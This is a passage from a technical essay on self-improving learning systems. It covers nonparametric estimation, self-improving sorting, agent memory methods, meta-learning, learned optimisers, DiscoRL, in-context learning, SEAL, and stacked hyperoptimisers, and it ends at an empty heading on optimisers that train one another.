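The best $m$ is now $(80n/9)^{1/(d+2)}$, and the error falls in proportion to $n^{-2/(d+2)}$. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires about 170 pairs with one input, 3,600 with two, 60 million with five, and 2.6 quadrillion with ten.

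If the designer knows only a limit on the curve's steepness, no method, however it averages, can guarantee a better exponent than $2/(d+2)$. Stone (1980) studied limits of this kind in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*. A stronger assumption can reduce the amount of data needed. In this example, $y$ is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, so a program built on that assumption can fit ten sets of bins side by side and needs about 5,500 pairs instead of 2.6 quadrillion. But somebody has to supply the assumption, since adding cells will never produce it.

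### A sorter that learns its inputs

In one branch of algorithm theory, "self-improving" describes programs that become faster with experience. Ailon, Chazelle and colleagues designed a program that sorts list after list of $n$ numbers in *Self-Improving Algorithms* (2009). They assume that the number in position $i$ always comes from the same source, that the sources are independent of one another, and that the program is given no other information about them.

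During training, the program pools about $\log n$ lists, sorts the pool and keeps every $(\log n)$-th value. The roughly $n$ values it keeps divide the number line into bins, each of which should receive only a few numbers from any new list. The program then uses more lists to count how often the number in each position falls in each bin. From these counts it builds one search tree per position, with the most frequently used bins near the top. To sort a new list, it finds each number's bin using the tree for that position, sorts the few numbers within each bin, and outputs the bins in order.

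The expected running time after training is

$$O\big(n + H(\pi)\big), \qquad H(\pi) = \sum_\pi p(\pi)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(\pi)}$$

where $p(\pi)$ is the probability that the numbers arrive in the order $\pi$. The entropy $H$ measures, in bits, how unpredictable that order is. A comparison between two numbers has two outcomes and so yields at most one bit, which means that no sorter based on comparisons can average fewer than $H$ of them. Ailon and colleagues' example gives each position two possible values, picked at random beforehand and equally likely to appear. With 1,000 positions there are at most $2^{1000}$ possible orders, so the entropy is at most 1,000 bits, compared with about 8,530 for a list in completely random order. A sorter that looks for patterns within a single list finds none, because each list on its own looks random. The trained sorter handles these lists in time proportional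 to their length.

The full set of trees takes space of order $n^2$. Pruning the trees reduces that to $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for any chosen $\varepsilon > 0$, but multiplies the running time by up to about $1/\varepsilon$. Ailon and colleagues prove that this trade-off is essentially the best possible. They also show why the method assumes that the numbers are independent. A sorter that reached the optimal time for every distribution, including those in which the numbers depend on one another, would need at least $2^{\Omega(n \log n)}$ bits of storage, more than any machine could hold even for short lists. *A Generalization of Self-Improving Algorithms* (Cheng, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) allows some dependence, with the numbers falling into hidden groups that are each driven by a single hidden variable. Sorting still takes $O(n + H)$ time when the functions linking the numbers to those variables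 are well behaved.

Like histogram regression, the sorter assumes no formula for its sources and sets its bins from the data. However, its size depends on the length of the lists, not on how many it has processed, and its trees stay fixed once training ends. If the sources change substantially, it must be retrained. It also avoids the problem with evaluators, because a badly built tree slows the sorting but never produces a wrong order.

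### Changes outside the weights

In the agent literature, "non-parametric" describes a change made outside the model's weights. Retrieval, in which a program looks up stored material and uses it in its predictions, is non-parametric in both this sense and the statistical one.

An early example is kNN-LM, a design from 2019. The program runs a trained language model over a large text. At every position it stores the model's internal vector for the preceding words, along with the word that came next. When it later has to predict a word, it finds the $k$ stored vectors closest to the current one and turns the words attached to them into probabilities, with closer neighbours counting for more. It then mixes these with the model's own probabilities:

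$$p(w) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(w) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(w)$$

Adding text to the store changes the predictions at once, with no training step. The method works like nearest-neighbour regression, but uses a neural network to measure the distances. Niu and colleagues count external memory as part of a model's state but list retrieval under extra computation, so under their scheme storing an entry is learning but looking one up is not.

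Agents usually store lessons written in ordinary language, and these don't always accumulate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose model rewrote all its notes after each task. At step 60 the notes ran to 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored without notes. The system had lost capacity in the statistical sense, even though both versions of the notes were non-parametric in the agent sense.

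Zhang and colleagues' own method, ACE, keeps the notes as separate numbered items. One model call attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into new items, which ordinary code then merges into the list. ACE raised the average score on AppWorld, a set of tasks that agents carry out by writing code for simulated apps, from 42.4 to 59.4. The score was still 57.2 when the lesson-writing step had no correct answers to consult and relied on signals such as whether the code ran. The notes helped only when there was a reliable way to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. On a task of labelling financial documents, which provided no such signal, the score fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent when an agent updated its notes as it went without the correct answers.

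More notes do not necessarily improve accuracy, either. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) ran ACE on a subset of the same financial task. ACE's notes grew from 12,000 tokens after one pass through the training data to 79,000 by the end, while accuracy fell from 71 to 70 per cent.

### A controlled test of agent memory

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that differed only in what they stored in memory, whereas most comparisons of agent memories change several things at once. The agents worked through 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on working websites such as a shop and a forum. After each task, the agent added an entry to its memory, and before the next one it retrieved the entry for the most similar earlier task. One version stored the full record of the agent's actions, and another stored reusable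 workflows. The paper's own method, also called ReasoningBank, stored up to three short lessons per task, drawn from failures as well as successes.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, the agent without memory completed 40.5 per cent of the tasks. Storing full records raised this to 42.1, workflows to 44.1 and lessons to 48.8. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the gain over no memory is clear but the lead over workflows is less certain. ReasoningBank also beat the next best version by 6.2 and 3.7 points with the other two models tested, so its lead is less likely to be luck. On the 187 shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures raised the success rate from 46.5 to 49.7 per cent, but this is a difference of only about six tasks, so the contribution of failures is harder to judge.

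The agent received no correct answers. The same model that did the tasks judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and it was right 72.7 per cent of the time on the shopping tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent, the agent's success rate hardly changed, even though it retrieves a single neighbour and so lacks the growing $k$ that Stone's theorem relies on to average errors away. One likely reason is that, whereas nearest-neighbour regression copies a height, the agent is instructed to consider at every step whether to use each lesson, so it can ignore a bad one.

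ReasoningBank keeps its update rule fixed. It uses the same instructions throughout to judge attempts and extract lessons, and it appends every new lesson without merging or deleting any. Earlier lessons still influence later ones indirectly, because they change how the agent acts and therefore what it has to learn from, much as a self-play model changes its own training data. Ouyang and colleagues describe one strategy whose lessons progressed from finding the right links to cross-checking the results against the task, all extracted with the same prompt.

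### Notes about how to write notes

Nothing restricts such notes to the subject of websites. Suppose an agent stores the advice that each lesson should name the step that failed, and suppose the program shows this advice to the model whenever it writes a lesson. The note is still stored data, yet it is now also part of the update rule. If $c$ stands for the lessons about tasks and $p$ for the stored advice on writing them, one round becomes

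$$c_{t+1} = W(c_t, D_t;\, p_t), \qquad p_{t+1} = V(p_t,\, \text{results of round } t)$$

This system can modify its own update rule without changing its weights or code. Whether the new rule is also used to make the next change to the rule depends on $V$. If the model reads $p$ while revising $p$, the current advice influences the next version. If a separate, fixed prompt controls the revision, the system has an ordinary outer loop.

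Ye and colleagues built the version with a fixed outer loop. Their equivalent of $p$ is a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts for turning past results into useful notes. In each round, one agent reads all earlier skills and their scores and writes a new skill. A second agent follows that skill to revise the notes. The program then scores the revised notes on held-back questions and keeps them if they beat the previous best. The skill can change almost anything about how the second agent works, including whether it edits the notes by hand or writes a program to do so. It does not control how the first agent writes the next skill, and each agent can read and write only the files its role requires. An agent that could edit its own code might be able to change more of the process.

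Ye and colleagues also tested how much the evolving skill contributed. On the financial task, the model alone scored 58 per cent. It scored 73 with notes written by an agent that had no skill to follow, 71 with a skill written once from the task description and never revised, and 75 with a skill that evolved over the rounds. The unrevised advice on note-taking was therefore, if anything, worse than none, and although evolution added four points, the evolved skill beat having no skill by only two. That difference could be chance, since Ye and colleagues used subsets of their data and report one figure for each version. In a second setting, where the agent saw each question only once and the skill could not evolve, the agent without a skill did better on three of the five benchmarks.

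The evolving version also learned from far fewer attempts than ACE, reaching 95 per cent accuracy on its training questions after 450 attempts, while ACE peaked at 94 per cent after 2,169. However, this compares two systems that people designed, and the full system carries its best notes from one round to the next. Showing that later skills are better at producing improvement would require a matched comparison of the first and last skills, each starting from empty notes.

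## Meta-learning: learning the learning procedure

In the methods described so far, a person chose the step size, the formula or the rule for the number of bins. Meta-learning leaves some of these choices to an outer program, which tests different options on many tasks. In *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) explains that learning raises a system's score over time, and meta-learning aims to make the score rise faster.

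### Two nested loops

Starting from parameters $\theta_0$, the inner loop applies its update rule, with settings $\varphi$, to one task's training pairs $D$ for $K$ steps:

$$\theta_{i+1} = U_\varphi(\theta_i, D), \qquad i = 0, \dots, K-1$$

The outer loop searches for the settings that give the lowest error after those $K$ steps, averaged over tasks:

$$\min_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\big[\,J(\theta_K(\varphi);\, D')\,\big]$$

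Here $D'$ is a second set of pairs from the same task, which the inner loop never uses. Without it, the outer loop would favour settings that fit the noise in $D$.

If $\theta_K$ changes smoothly with $\varphi$, the outer loop can use gradient descent as well:

$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi - \beta\,\nabla_\varphi J(\theta_K(\varphi);\, D')$$

This is one choice of the fixed outer rule $V$, with its own step size $\beta$. The settings affect every inner step, so the calculation has to work back through all $K$ steps, which takes a lot of computation when $K$ is large. An evolutionary search over $\varphi$ avoids this because it uses only the error at the end of each inner loop.

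### A family of curves

To turn the toy problem into a family of tasks, suppose each has the form

$$y = ax^2 + \varepsilon$$

with a new value of $a$ each time, spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The program fits $c_0 + c_1x + c_2x^2 + c_3x^3$, which covers this family and many other curves. Fitting all four coefficients to 100 pairs by least squares leaves an error of about $4 \times 0.1/100 = 0.004$ above the noise floor. A designer who knew the family would fit only $c_2$ and reduce that to 0.001. The outer loop has to discover the same thing from the tasks.

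It can do so by adjusting a starting value $s_j$ and a step size $\eta_j$ for each coefficient. Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, a well-known method from 2017, learns only the starting values. The version here learns the step sizes too. With a single inner step, the whole algorithm is:

1. Draw a task, and collect training pairs $D$ and fresh pairs $D'$ from it.
2. Set each $c_j$ to $s_j$, and compute $g_j$, the slope of the error on $D$ with respect to $c_j$.
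3. Take the inner step, $c_j = s_j - \eta_j g_j$.
4. Compute $g'_j$, the slope of the error on $D'$ at the new coefficients.
5. Change each step size to $\eta_j + \beta\, g_j g'_j$.
6. Change each starting value to $s_j - \beta\big(g'_j - \sum_i \eta_i H_{ij}\, g'_i\big)$, where $H_{ij}$ is the average of $2x^{i+j}$ over $D$.
7. Return to step 1 with the new settings.

Step 5 increases a step size if going further in the same direction would have lowered the error on the fresh pairs, and reduces it if the inner step overshot or followed noise. The sum in step 6 accounts for how a different starting value would also have changed the slopes in step 2.

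With 100 pairs per task, $s_2$ settles near 1, the average value of $a$. With this start, the error is 0.017 above the floor before the program uses any pairs from a new task, compared with 0.217 if every coefficient starts at zero. The step size $\eta_2$ settles near 2.3. At first $\eta_0$ rises too, because a constant removes part of the error, but it falls back almost to zero as $c_2$ removes that part instead. The slopes for $c_1$ and $c_3$ reflect only chance, so their step sizes shrink to zero. The program now fits only $a$. Its error on a new task is about 0.0012 above the floor after one inner step and about 0.001 after a few more.

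If the same program is then given pairs from $y = x^3$, it can change only $c_2$. The best value for $c_2$ is 0, because $x^2$ is even and $x^3$ is odd. This leaves the error 1/7 (about 0.143) above the floor, the same as predicting zero everywhere. The best straight line reaches 0.023, and before meta-learning the four-coefficient program would have reached about 0.004 with 100 pairs. The program's formula still contains $x^3$, but the outer loop has set the step size for that term to zero.

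Meta-learning's benefit on a familiar task shrinks as data accumulate. With $n$ pairs, it reduces the error by about $0.3/n$, which is 0.003 at 100 pairs and 0.00003 at 10,000. The error on the cubic stays at 1/7 however many pairs arrive. Training on more tasks of the form $ax^2$ would not reduce it either, because the person who chose the family of tasks would have to include cubics.

### From single settings to whole programs

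An outer loop can set as little as one hyperparameter. Choosing the number of bins by cross-validation is an example, run on a single task. Architecture search sets the form of the model, such as the number of layers in a network and the connections between them. On the toy family, a search over polynomial degree would select 2 and reach an error about 0.003 above the floor, because it would still fit $c_0$ and $c_1$. In the simplest form of architecture search, each candidate needs its own training run, so searching over large networks takes a lot of compute.

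Kirsch arranges the more ambitious methods along a continuum by how much structure is built in. MAML is towards the more structured end because it keeps gradient descent and learns only the initial parameters. Networks that learn the whole procedure from data, with very little built in, are towards the other end. Built-in structure lets a method benefit from what people already know about learning, but methods with less of it can find procedures that nobody designed.

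AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google project, searched over the text of whole learning programs. Each candidate began as an empty program with three functions, for setting up a model, making predictions and learning from errors. Evolution added, removed and altered basic mathematical operations in these functions. On simple image tasks, it rediscovered small neural networks and gradient descent. In more recent work, language models write the algorithm. In *DiscoGen* (2026), an automatic prompt-improver wrote advice for a model that had to develop a reinforcement-learning algorithm on two games, Breakout and Freeway, and would also face hidden games. According to the advice, sacrificing one of the two games hurts performance on the hidden ones, and very large networks can hurt it too. An algorithm tuned to a few tasks may work only on those, as in the cubic problem.

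### Learned optimisers

Adam, a hand-designed rule often used for large networks, extends gradient descent by using running averages of past slopes to scale each step. A learned optimiser replaces such formulas with a small neural network with weights $\varphi$. For each parameter of the model being trained, the small network receives the current slope and some running averages, and outputs the change to make.

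Ren and colleagues credit Yoshua Bengio and others with showing in 1991 that a network's learning rule could itself have adjustable parameters. The largest effort since was VeLO, from 2022. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO's outer loop used 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip), about ten times the computation used for GPT-3. VeLO beat Adam on a wide range of tasks but did not generalise to models with more than 600 million parameters.

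VeLO's successors need far less compute. *Celo* (2025) took 24 GPU-hours to train. With the same amount of compute, VeLO's architecture did worse than Celo's simpler design, and a larger version of VeLO's network scored only slightly better than a smaller one. All the optimisers tested did much worse without task augmentation, which alters the training tasks to make them more varied.

Celo2 needed only 4.5 GPU-hours. Its outer loop trained the small network on four image-classification tasks with 8×8-pixel images, in runs of 100 to 2,000 inner steps. It used an evolutionary method that can update $\varphi$ every 50 steps instead of waiting for the end of a run. When Celo2 trains a model, the small network first outputs a proposed change for every parameter. A fixed procedure then adjusts each table of proposed changes so that no direction dominates, and scales the result to a standard size.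 Finally, the optimiser multiplies the change by a step size the user chooses.

Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo2 on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its training. It remained stable and was at least competitive with well-tuned Adam. On a large image-recognition task that ran for 50,000 steps, it reached VeLO's final error in about half as many steps. The comparison with VeLO somewhat favoured Celo2, which had the best of seven step sizes for each task, while VeLO set its own. Part of the advantage also comes from human designs. A version that left out both the adjustment of directions and the use of Adam for certain parameters was stable but less accurate.

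Celo2 transferred further than its predecessors partly because it learned less. Celo had also learned how the step size should change over a run, and Moudgil and colleagues attribute its failure on large tasks to this. A good schedule for a small image classifier can be a bad one for a language model, just as fitting only $c_2$ is bad for a cubic. Celo2 leaves the step size to the user and fixes the size of the output, which limits the outer loop to learning what large and small tasks have in common.

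### DiscoRL and the whole learning rule

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from the rewards it receives. Designers have to decide what the agent should predict, such as its total future reward, and how prediction errors should change its behaviour. The 2020 paper *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* set out to learn both. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that the rule learned in simple settings, such as grid worlds, transferred to Atari games.

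Google DeepMind's DiscoRL took this much further (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). Each agent outputs its choice of action along with predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance. A separate neural network, the meta-network, takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input. It outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have produced, and gradient descent adjusts the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The meta-network's weights, $\varphi$, start out random, so the first agents learn nothing useful.

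In the outer loop, a large population of agents shares one meta-network, and each agent plays in its own environment. After some inner updates, the outer loop measures how well the agents perform. It then works back through the updates to find how a small change in the meta-network would have raised the agents' rewards, and makes that change. New agents replace old ones after 20 million to 200 million steps, according to Gaspard, so the rule has to work for untrained agents as well as trained ones. When discovery ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

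Oh and colleagues produced two rules. They discovered Disco57 on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to discover Disco103. They also tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which had played no part in discovery. They report that the rules beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. The rules also worked with unfamiliar kinds of observation and action, and for agents with many more parameters than those used in discovery. Performance improved with more, and more varied, training environments. Some of the predictions had acquired a recognisable meaning, such as signalling that a large reward was coming.

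The outer loop took a lot of compute. Gaspard reports that discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 reached its best form after roughly 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total. The search does not have to be repeated, because anyone can now use the released rule.

### Outside tests of the discovered rule

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), Goldie, Wang and colleagues complained of a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such algorithms. Two papers from 2026 tested the released Disco103 rule in new conditions, with mixed results.

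Gaspard trained small agents on six tasks, four of them Atari games, using a short list of numbers as input instead of images. Disco103 did worse than DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015, on four of the six. It scored higher on Qbert, averaging 874 against DQN's 409, and on Seaquest, averaging 441 against 389, though the Seaquest difference is small compared with the spread between runs. Each agent had 4 million steps, whereas DeepMind evaluated its rule on Atari over 200 million. The agents were also much simpler than those used to discover the rule. The test therefore shows that the rule loses its advantage outside the conditions in which it was discovered, but it does not show that DeepMind's results were wrong.

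In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) paired Disco103 agents with partners that were also learning, which never happened during the rule's discovery. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when the trained agent played with the untrained version of its partner, the pair scored 0.12 less than two untrained agents, so the gain had come from the partner. The discovered rule did better in a cooperative kitchen game, where Disco103 agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with a standard hand-designed rule scored 18.49 with their own partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones.

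Gaspard's main experiment tested whether a program could supply the training environments. He generated games whose rules and rewards came from random neural networks, kept those in which a version of DQN learned to beat simple patterns of action, and used 16 of them to discover a new learning rule. On all 26 games tested, including six designed by people, new agents trained with this rule scored higher than agents trained with the random rule the search started from. DQN did better than the discovered rule on most of the generated games and on all six human-designed ones. The search was a single run of 225 million steps, less than one per cent of the number used for Disco57, so a longer search might close the gap. A person still designed the generator and chose the test that each game had to pass.

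### Learning inside a frozen network

In all the methods above, the inner loop changes the weights of an agent or model, but a network can also learn a task with its weights fixed. As the network reads a sequence, it stores information about what it has read in numbers called activations. If the sequence consists of examples from a task, the network can use this information to work out the task and predict the next answer. This is called in-context learning, and large language models do it when a prompt contains a few worked examples.

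Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, treat such a network as a function from a set of examples and a new input to a prediction. They count it as a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as the set of examples grows. To train one, the outer loop minimises

$$J(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\,\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\varphi(D_{1:j-1},\, x_j),\; y_j\big)\right]$$

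where $D$ is a task with $N$ examples, $f_\varphi$ is the network, $D_{1:j-1}$ is the list of examples before the $j$-th, and $\ell$ is the error of one prediction. Gradient descent on $J$ sets the weights $\varphi$. Nothing in the formula specifies how the network should learn, but it can keep the sum low only by making good use of the earlier examples.

A network trained this way on the toy family could learn to estimate $a$ from the pairs it is given. But if it were trained only on the tasks $a = 0.5$ and $a = 1.5$, it could do just as well on them by memorising both curves and identifying which one the pairs came from. On a new task with $a = 0.8$, it would then predict the curve for $a = 0.5$ and have an error of 0.018 above the floor, about 18 times the error from estimating $a$ with 100 pairs.

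Kirsch and colleagues observed both kinds of behaviour in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They made tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by mixing the pixels with random weights and shuffling the ten labels. When trained on few tasks, the network memorised them all and gained nothing from the examples it was given. With more tasks, its predictions improved as it was given more examples, but only on tasks from its training, so it was recognising them. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, predictions also improved on new tasks, including some made from pictures of clothing.

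The table gives each method's accuracy on the hundredth example of a new task, after it has seen 99 labelled examples. The outer loops used only tasks made from MNIST. Guessing would score about 10 per cent.

| Inner loop | Digits | Clothing | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 70.3 | 50.8 | 14.8 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 17.4 |
| In-context, LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 12.1 |
| In-context, transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 19.4 |
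| In-context, VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 24.1 |

MAML did worse than plain gradient descent on digits and clothing. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that MAML mostly works by reusing features shared between tasks, and the random mixing leaves few of those. VSML, from 2021, scored highest. KAUST, the Saudi university where Schmidhuber works, describes it as a network whose weights are replaced by tiny networks that discover their own learning method. The tiny networks share their parameters, so VSML has more built-in structure than the transformer. None of the methods did well on photographs with 99 examples, though the transformer reached about 45 per cent when a separate network, already trained on photographs, processed the images first.

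The amount of memory available while reading predicted performance better than the number of weights did. An LSTM, an older kind of network, compresses everything it has read into a fixed number of activations, whereas a transformer's memory grows with the sequence. Like the non-parametric methods, a transformer therefore stores more numbers as it receives more examples.

General learning also appeared suddenly. In one case the outer loop made almost no progress for about 35,000 steps, then the error fell sharply. This plateau grew longer with more tasks, and some runs were still on it when training stopped at 50,000 steps. Using one fixed order of labels for part of each batch removed the plateau, because the network could first memorise something easy and then move on to general learning. A wider range of tasks therefore made general learning possible but could also make it harder for the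 outer loop to find.

The earlier objection that a large network might contain other learning procedures is correct in this sense. Whether it does depends on the tasks and on the outer loop that set its weights. Such a network loses what it learned in context when its memory is cleared. Kirsch and colleagues note that ordinary learning algorithms process millions of inputs, which is still difficult for a network that must store what it learns in its activations.

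### A model trained to write its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a borderline case between self-training and meta-learning. The aim was for a language model to absorb a text so that it could later answer questions about it without seeing it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model directly on a passage raised accuracy only from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent. SEAL has the model first write its own training material, called a self-edit, which for this task is a list of the passage's implications.

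In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes several self-edits, and trains a separate copy of itself on each. Every copy then answers questions about the passage from memory. In the outer loop, the program picks out the self-edit that improved the answers most and trains the original model to write more like it. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $e$ for a self-edit, the inner loop and the basic form of the reward are

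$$\theta' = \text{train}(\theta, e), \qquad r(e) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ answers better than } \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

SEAL differs from self-play in its reward. Absolute Zero rewards its proposer according to how hard the tasks are for the current solver, while SEAL rewards material for how much a model improves after training on it, which is the objective of meta-learning. In the other examples here, one set of numbers, $\varphi$, controlled the learning and another, $\theta$, did the task, but SEAL uses the same weights for both.

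Accuracy was 39.7 per cent when an untrained model wrote the implications. It rose to 47.0 after two rounds of the outer loop, with 50 passages in each, slightly above the 46.3 that the same model reached with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. Each further round added less. When the model trained on 200 passages at once, the gap was smaller, with accuracy at 43.8 per cent using SEAL's implications and 41.0 using the untrained model's.

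Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on visual puzzles, where a self-edit chose a step size, a number of passes and ways of varying the examples. The number of successful self-edits rose from 8 to 29 out of 40 (20 to 72.5 per cent), but the test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. The researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings, and a configuration designed by people solved all eight.

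SEAL has practical limits too. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the program has to train and test a whole model. Every passage needs questions with known answers. As the model learned new passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined.

People also wrote the instruction to list implications. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) instead had an 8-billion-parameter model write its own instructions for producing training data and choose several training settings. With an archive of its best and worst past instructions to consult, the model peaked at 45.1 per cent. This beat the instruction to list implications, but not the best human-written one, which asked for the passage to be rewritten in several ways and reached 50.3 per cent. The model's instructions soon became very similar to one another, and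 the archive could speed this up. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the search may need an explicit reward for novelty. The training rule, next-word prediction, stayed fixed.

### What stays fixed in the outer loop

Meta-learning can rewrite the inner update rule but not the outer one. The toy program can alter $\eta_2$ but not $\beta$, and DiscoRL's meta-network can alter how agents learn but not how the outer loop adjusts the meta-network. As Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, somebody still has to design the outer loop. A third loop that learned $\beta$ would need its own update rule. To avoid adding more loops, researchers have tried having learned optimisers train themselves.

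In most of these systems, the improved rule takes no part in its own next improvement. A better DiscoRL rule trains better agents, and their results inform the next change, but the same meta-gradient calculation still produces that change. SEAL comes closer, because the improved model writes the next round of self-edits. During in-context learning, what a network holds in its memory affects how it processes the next example, so it can in principle change the way it learns while it reads. Kirsch and Schmidhuber show that a network with enough memory can imitate one that rewrites all its own weights. But in almost all such networks, a fixed outer loop produces the weights that make this possible.

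Meta-learning reduces the data needed to learn familiar tasks. To get within 0.001 of the noise floor, the toy program needs about 400 pairs before meta-learning and about 100 after it. Once the outer loop has found the right settings, training on more tasks of the same kind doesn't reduce this number further. SEAL's gains also shrank after two rounds. For the improvement to be recursive, the outer loop would also have to get better at finding learning rules. This has happened with learned optimisers, where the compute used by the outer loop fell from 4,000 TPU-months for VeLO to 4.5 GPU-hours for Celo2, but human researchers made the changes that reduced it.

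## Attempts to remove the fixed outer level

Each added loop needs an update rule of its own. Written out as an argument, this regress has four premises:

1. Every learned update rule came from changes made by some update rule.
2. Every update rule in a program is either learned or fixed.
3. No rule helps to produce itself, either directly or through other rules.
4. A program contains finitely many rules.

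Every learned rule was produced by another rule, which may itself have been learned. This chain can't loop back on itself or go on forever, so it must end in a fixed rule.

For this conclusion, a rule counts as fixed only if the program can't change it at any point in its run. People write the first version of every program, but that doesn't make its rules fixed, because the program might later replace everything they wrote.

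Some researchers accept that the outer rule stays fixed and try to make it matter less by stacking optimisers on top of one another. Others reject the assumption that no rule helps to produce itself, and either let learned rules train one another or merge all the levels into a single program that changes itself.

### Stacks of optimisers

Gradient descent can tune its own step size. Write $f'(\theta)$ for the slope of the error $f$ at $\theta$, and let the step size vary from one update to the next:

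$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta_i\, f'(\theta_{i-1})$$

The chain rule shows how a slightly larger $\eta_i$ would have changed the error. Since $\theta_{i-1}$ was settled before $\eta_i$ came into play, only the last term matters:

$$\frac{\partial f(\theta_i)}{\partial \eta_i} = f'(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial \theta_i}{\partial \eta_i} = -f'(\theta_i)\, f'(\theta_{i-1})$$

Gradient descent on the step size, with a rate $\kappa$ of its own, is therefore

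$$\eta_{i+1} = \eta_i + \kappa\, f'(\theta_i)\, f'(\theta_{i-1})$$

The step size grows while successive slopes have the same sign, because $\theta$ is still moving towards the minimum, and shrinks when the signs differ, because the last update overshot it.

For example, when $f = \theta^2/2$, the slope is $\theta$. If $\theta$ starts at 1, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the first update brings it to 0.9. The slopes so far are 1 and 0.9, so the step size rises to $0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.19$. The second update brings $\theta$ to $0.9 - 0.19 \times 0.9 = 0.729$, where a fixed step of 0.1 would have reached only 0.81.

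The rate $\kappa$ affects the error through $\eta$, so the slope of the error with respect to $\kappa$ can be calculated in the same way, and a third optimiser can use it to adjust $\kappa$. The table shows $\theta$ over four updates, with the third optimiser's rate also set to 0.1.

| Update | Fixed step size | Learned step size | Learned step size and learned $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
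| 2 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.543 | 0.514 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.382 | 0.328 |

Each new level helps, but the designer must also choose a number for it. When only the step size is learned, $\eta$ stops growing near 0.33 because the slopes used to update it shrink as $\theta$ approaches zero. A step size of 1 would have reached the minimum in a single update. If the designer picks $\kappa = 1$ instead of 0.1, the second update happens to land exactly on the minimum. With $\kappa = 10$, the second update moves $\theta$ to −7.29 and the third moves it to about −419.

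A 2018 paper predicted that the designer's choice would matter less as the stack grew taller. *Gradient Descent* (Chandra, Xie and colleagues, 2022) made this prediction practical to test by having software compute the slopes at every level automatically. A preliminary version (Chandra, Meijer and colleagues, 2019) started every level with the same step size and trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Each added level widened the range of starting values that worked by roughly a factor of ten, until the benefit ran out at five or six levels. The range widened only towards smaller values, and every stack did badly when the starting value was above 100.

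The later version covers larger networks. On the digits, a default step size of 0.01 gave a test error of 8.99 per cent, and learning the step size cut this to 4.81 per cent. On a standard image network, Chandra and colleagues tried nine combinations of good and bad starting values for the step size and for momentum, a setting that carries part of each update over into the next. The learned settings did at least as well as fixed ones in all nine. For a network that predicts text one character at a time, learning gave no improvement when it started from a step size chosen by experts, but it helped a lot when the starting value was too low. The largest improvement came from retraining a large image network with a step size of one millionth. Its error was 91.5 per cent with that step fixed and 11 per cent with one optimiser stacked on top. Each level added only 1 or 2 per cent to the running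 time.

These tests still depended on the designer's judgement. On anything larger than the digit network, training broke down if the higher levels started with rates that were too large, so Chandra and colleagues gave each level a smaller starting value than the one below. They also used one set of higher-level values when the bottom step size was tiny and a set of much smaller values when it was not. Choosing between the sets requires some knowledge of the right step size. The stacks also can't recover from a bottom step size that is far too high, because training diverges before the upper levels have any effect.

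In every stack, the top learning rate, the error being minimised and the form of the update rule at each level stay fixed. The optimisers can adjust numbers inside gradient descent but can't replace it with another method. Stacking therefore doesn't end the regress, but it makes the regress less of a practical problem, because the one number that a person still has to choose needs less care.

### Optimisers that train one another

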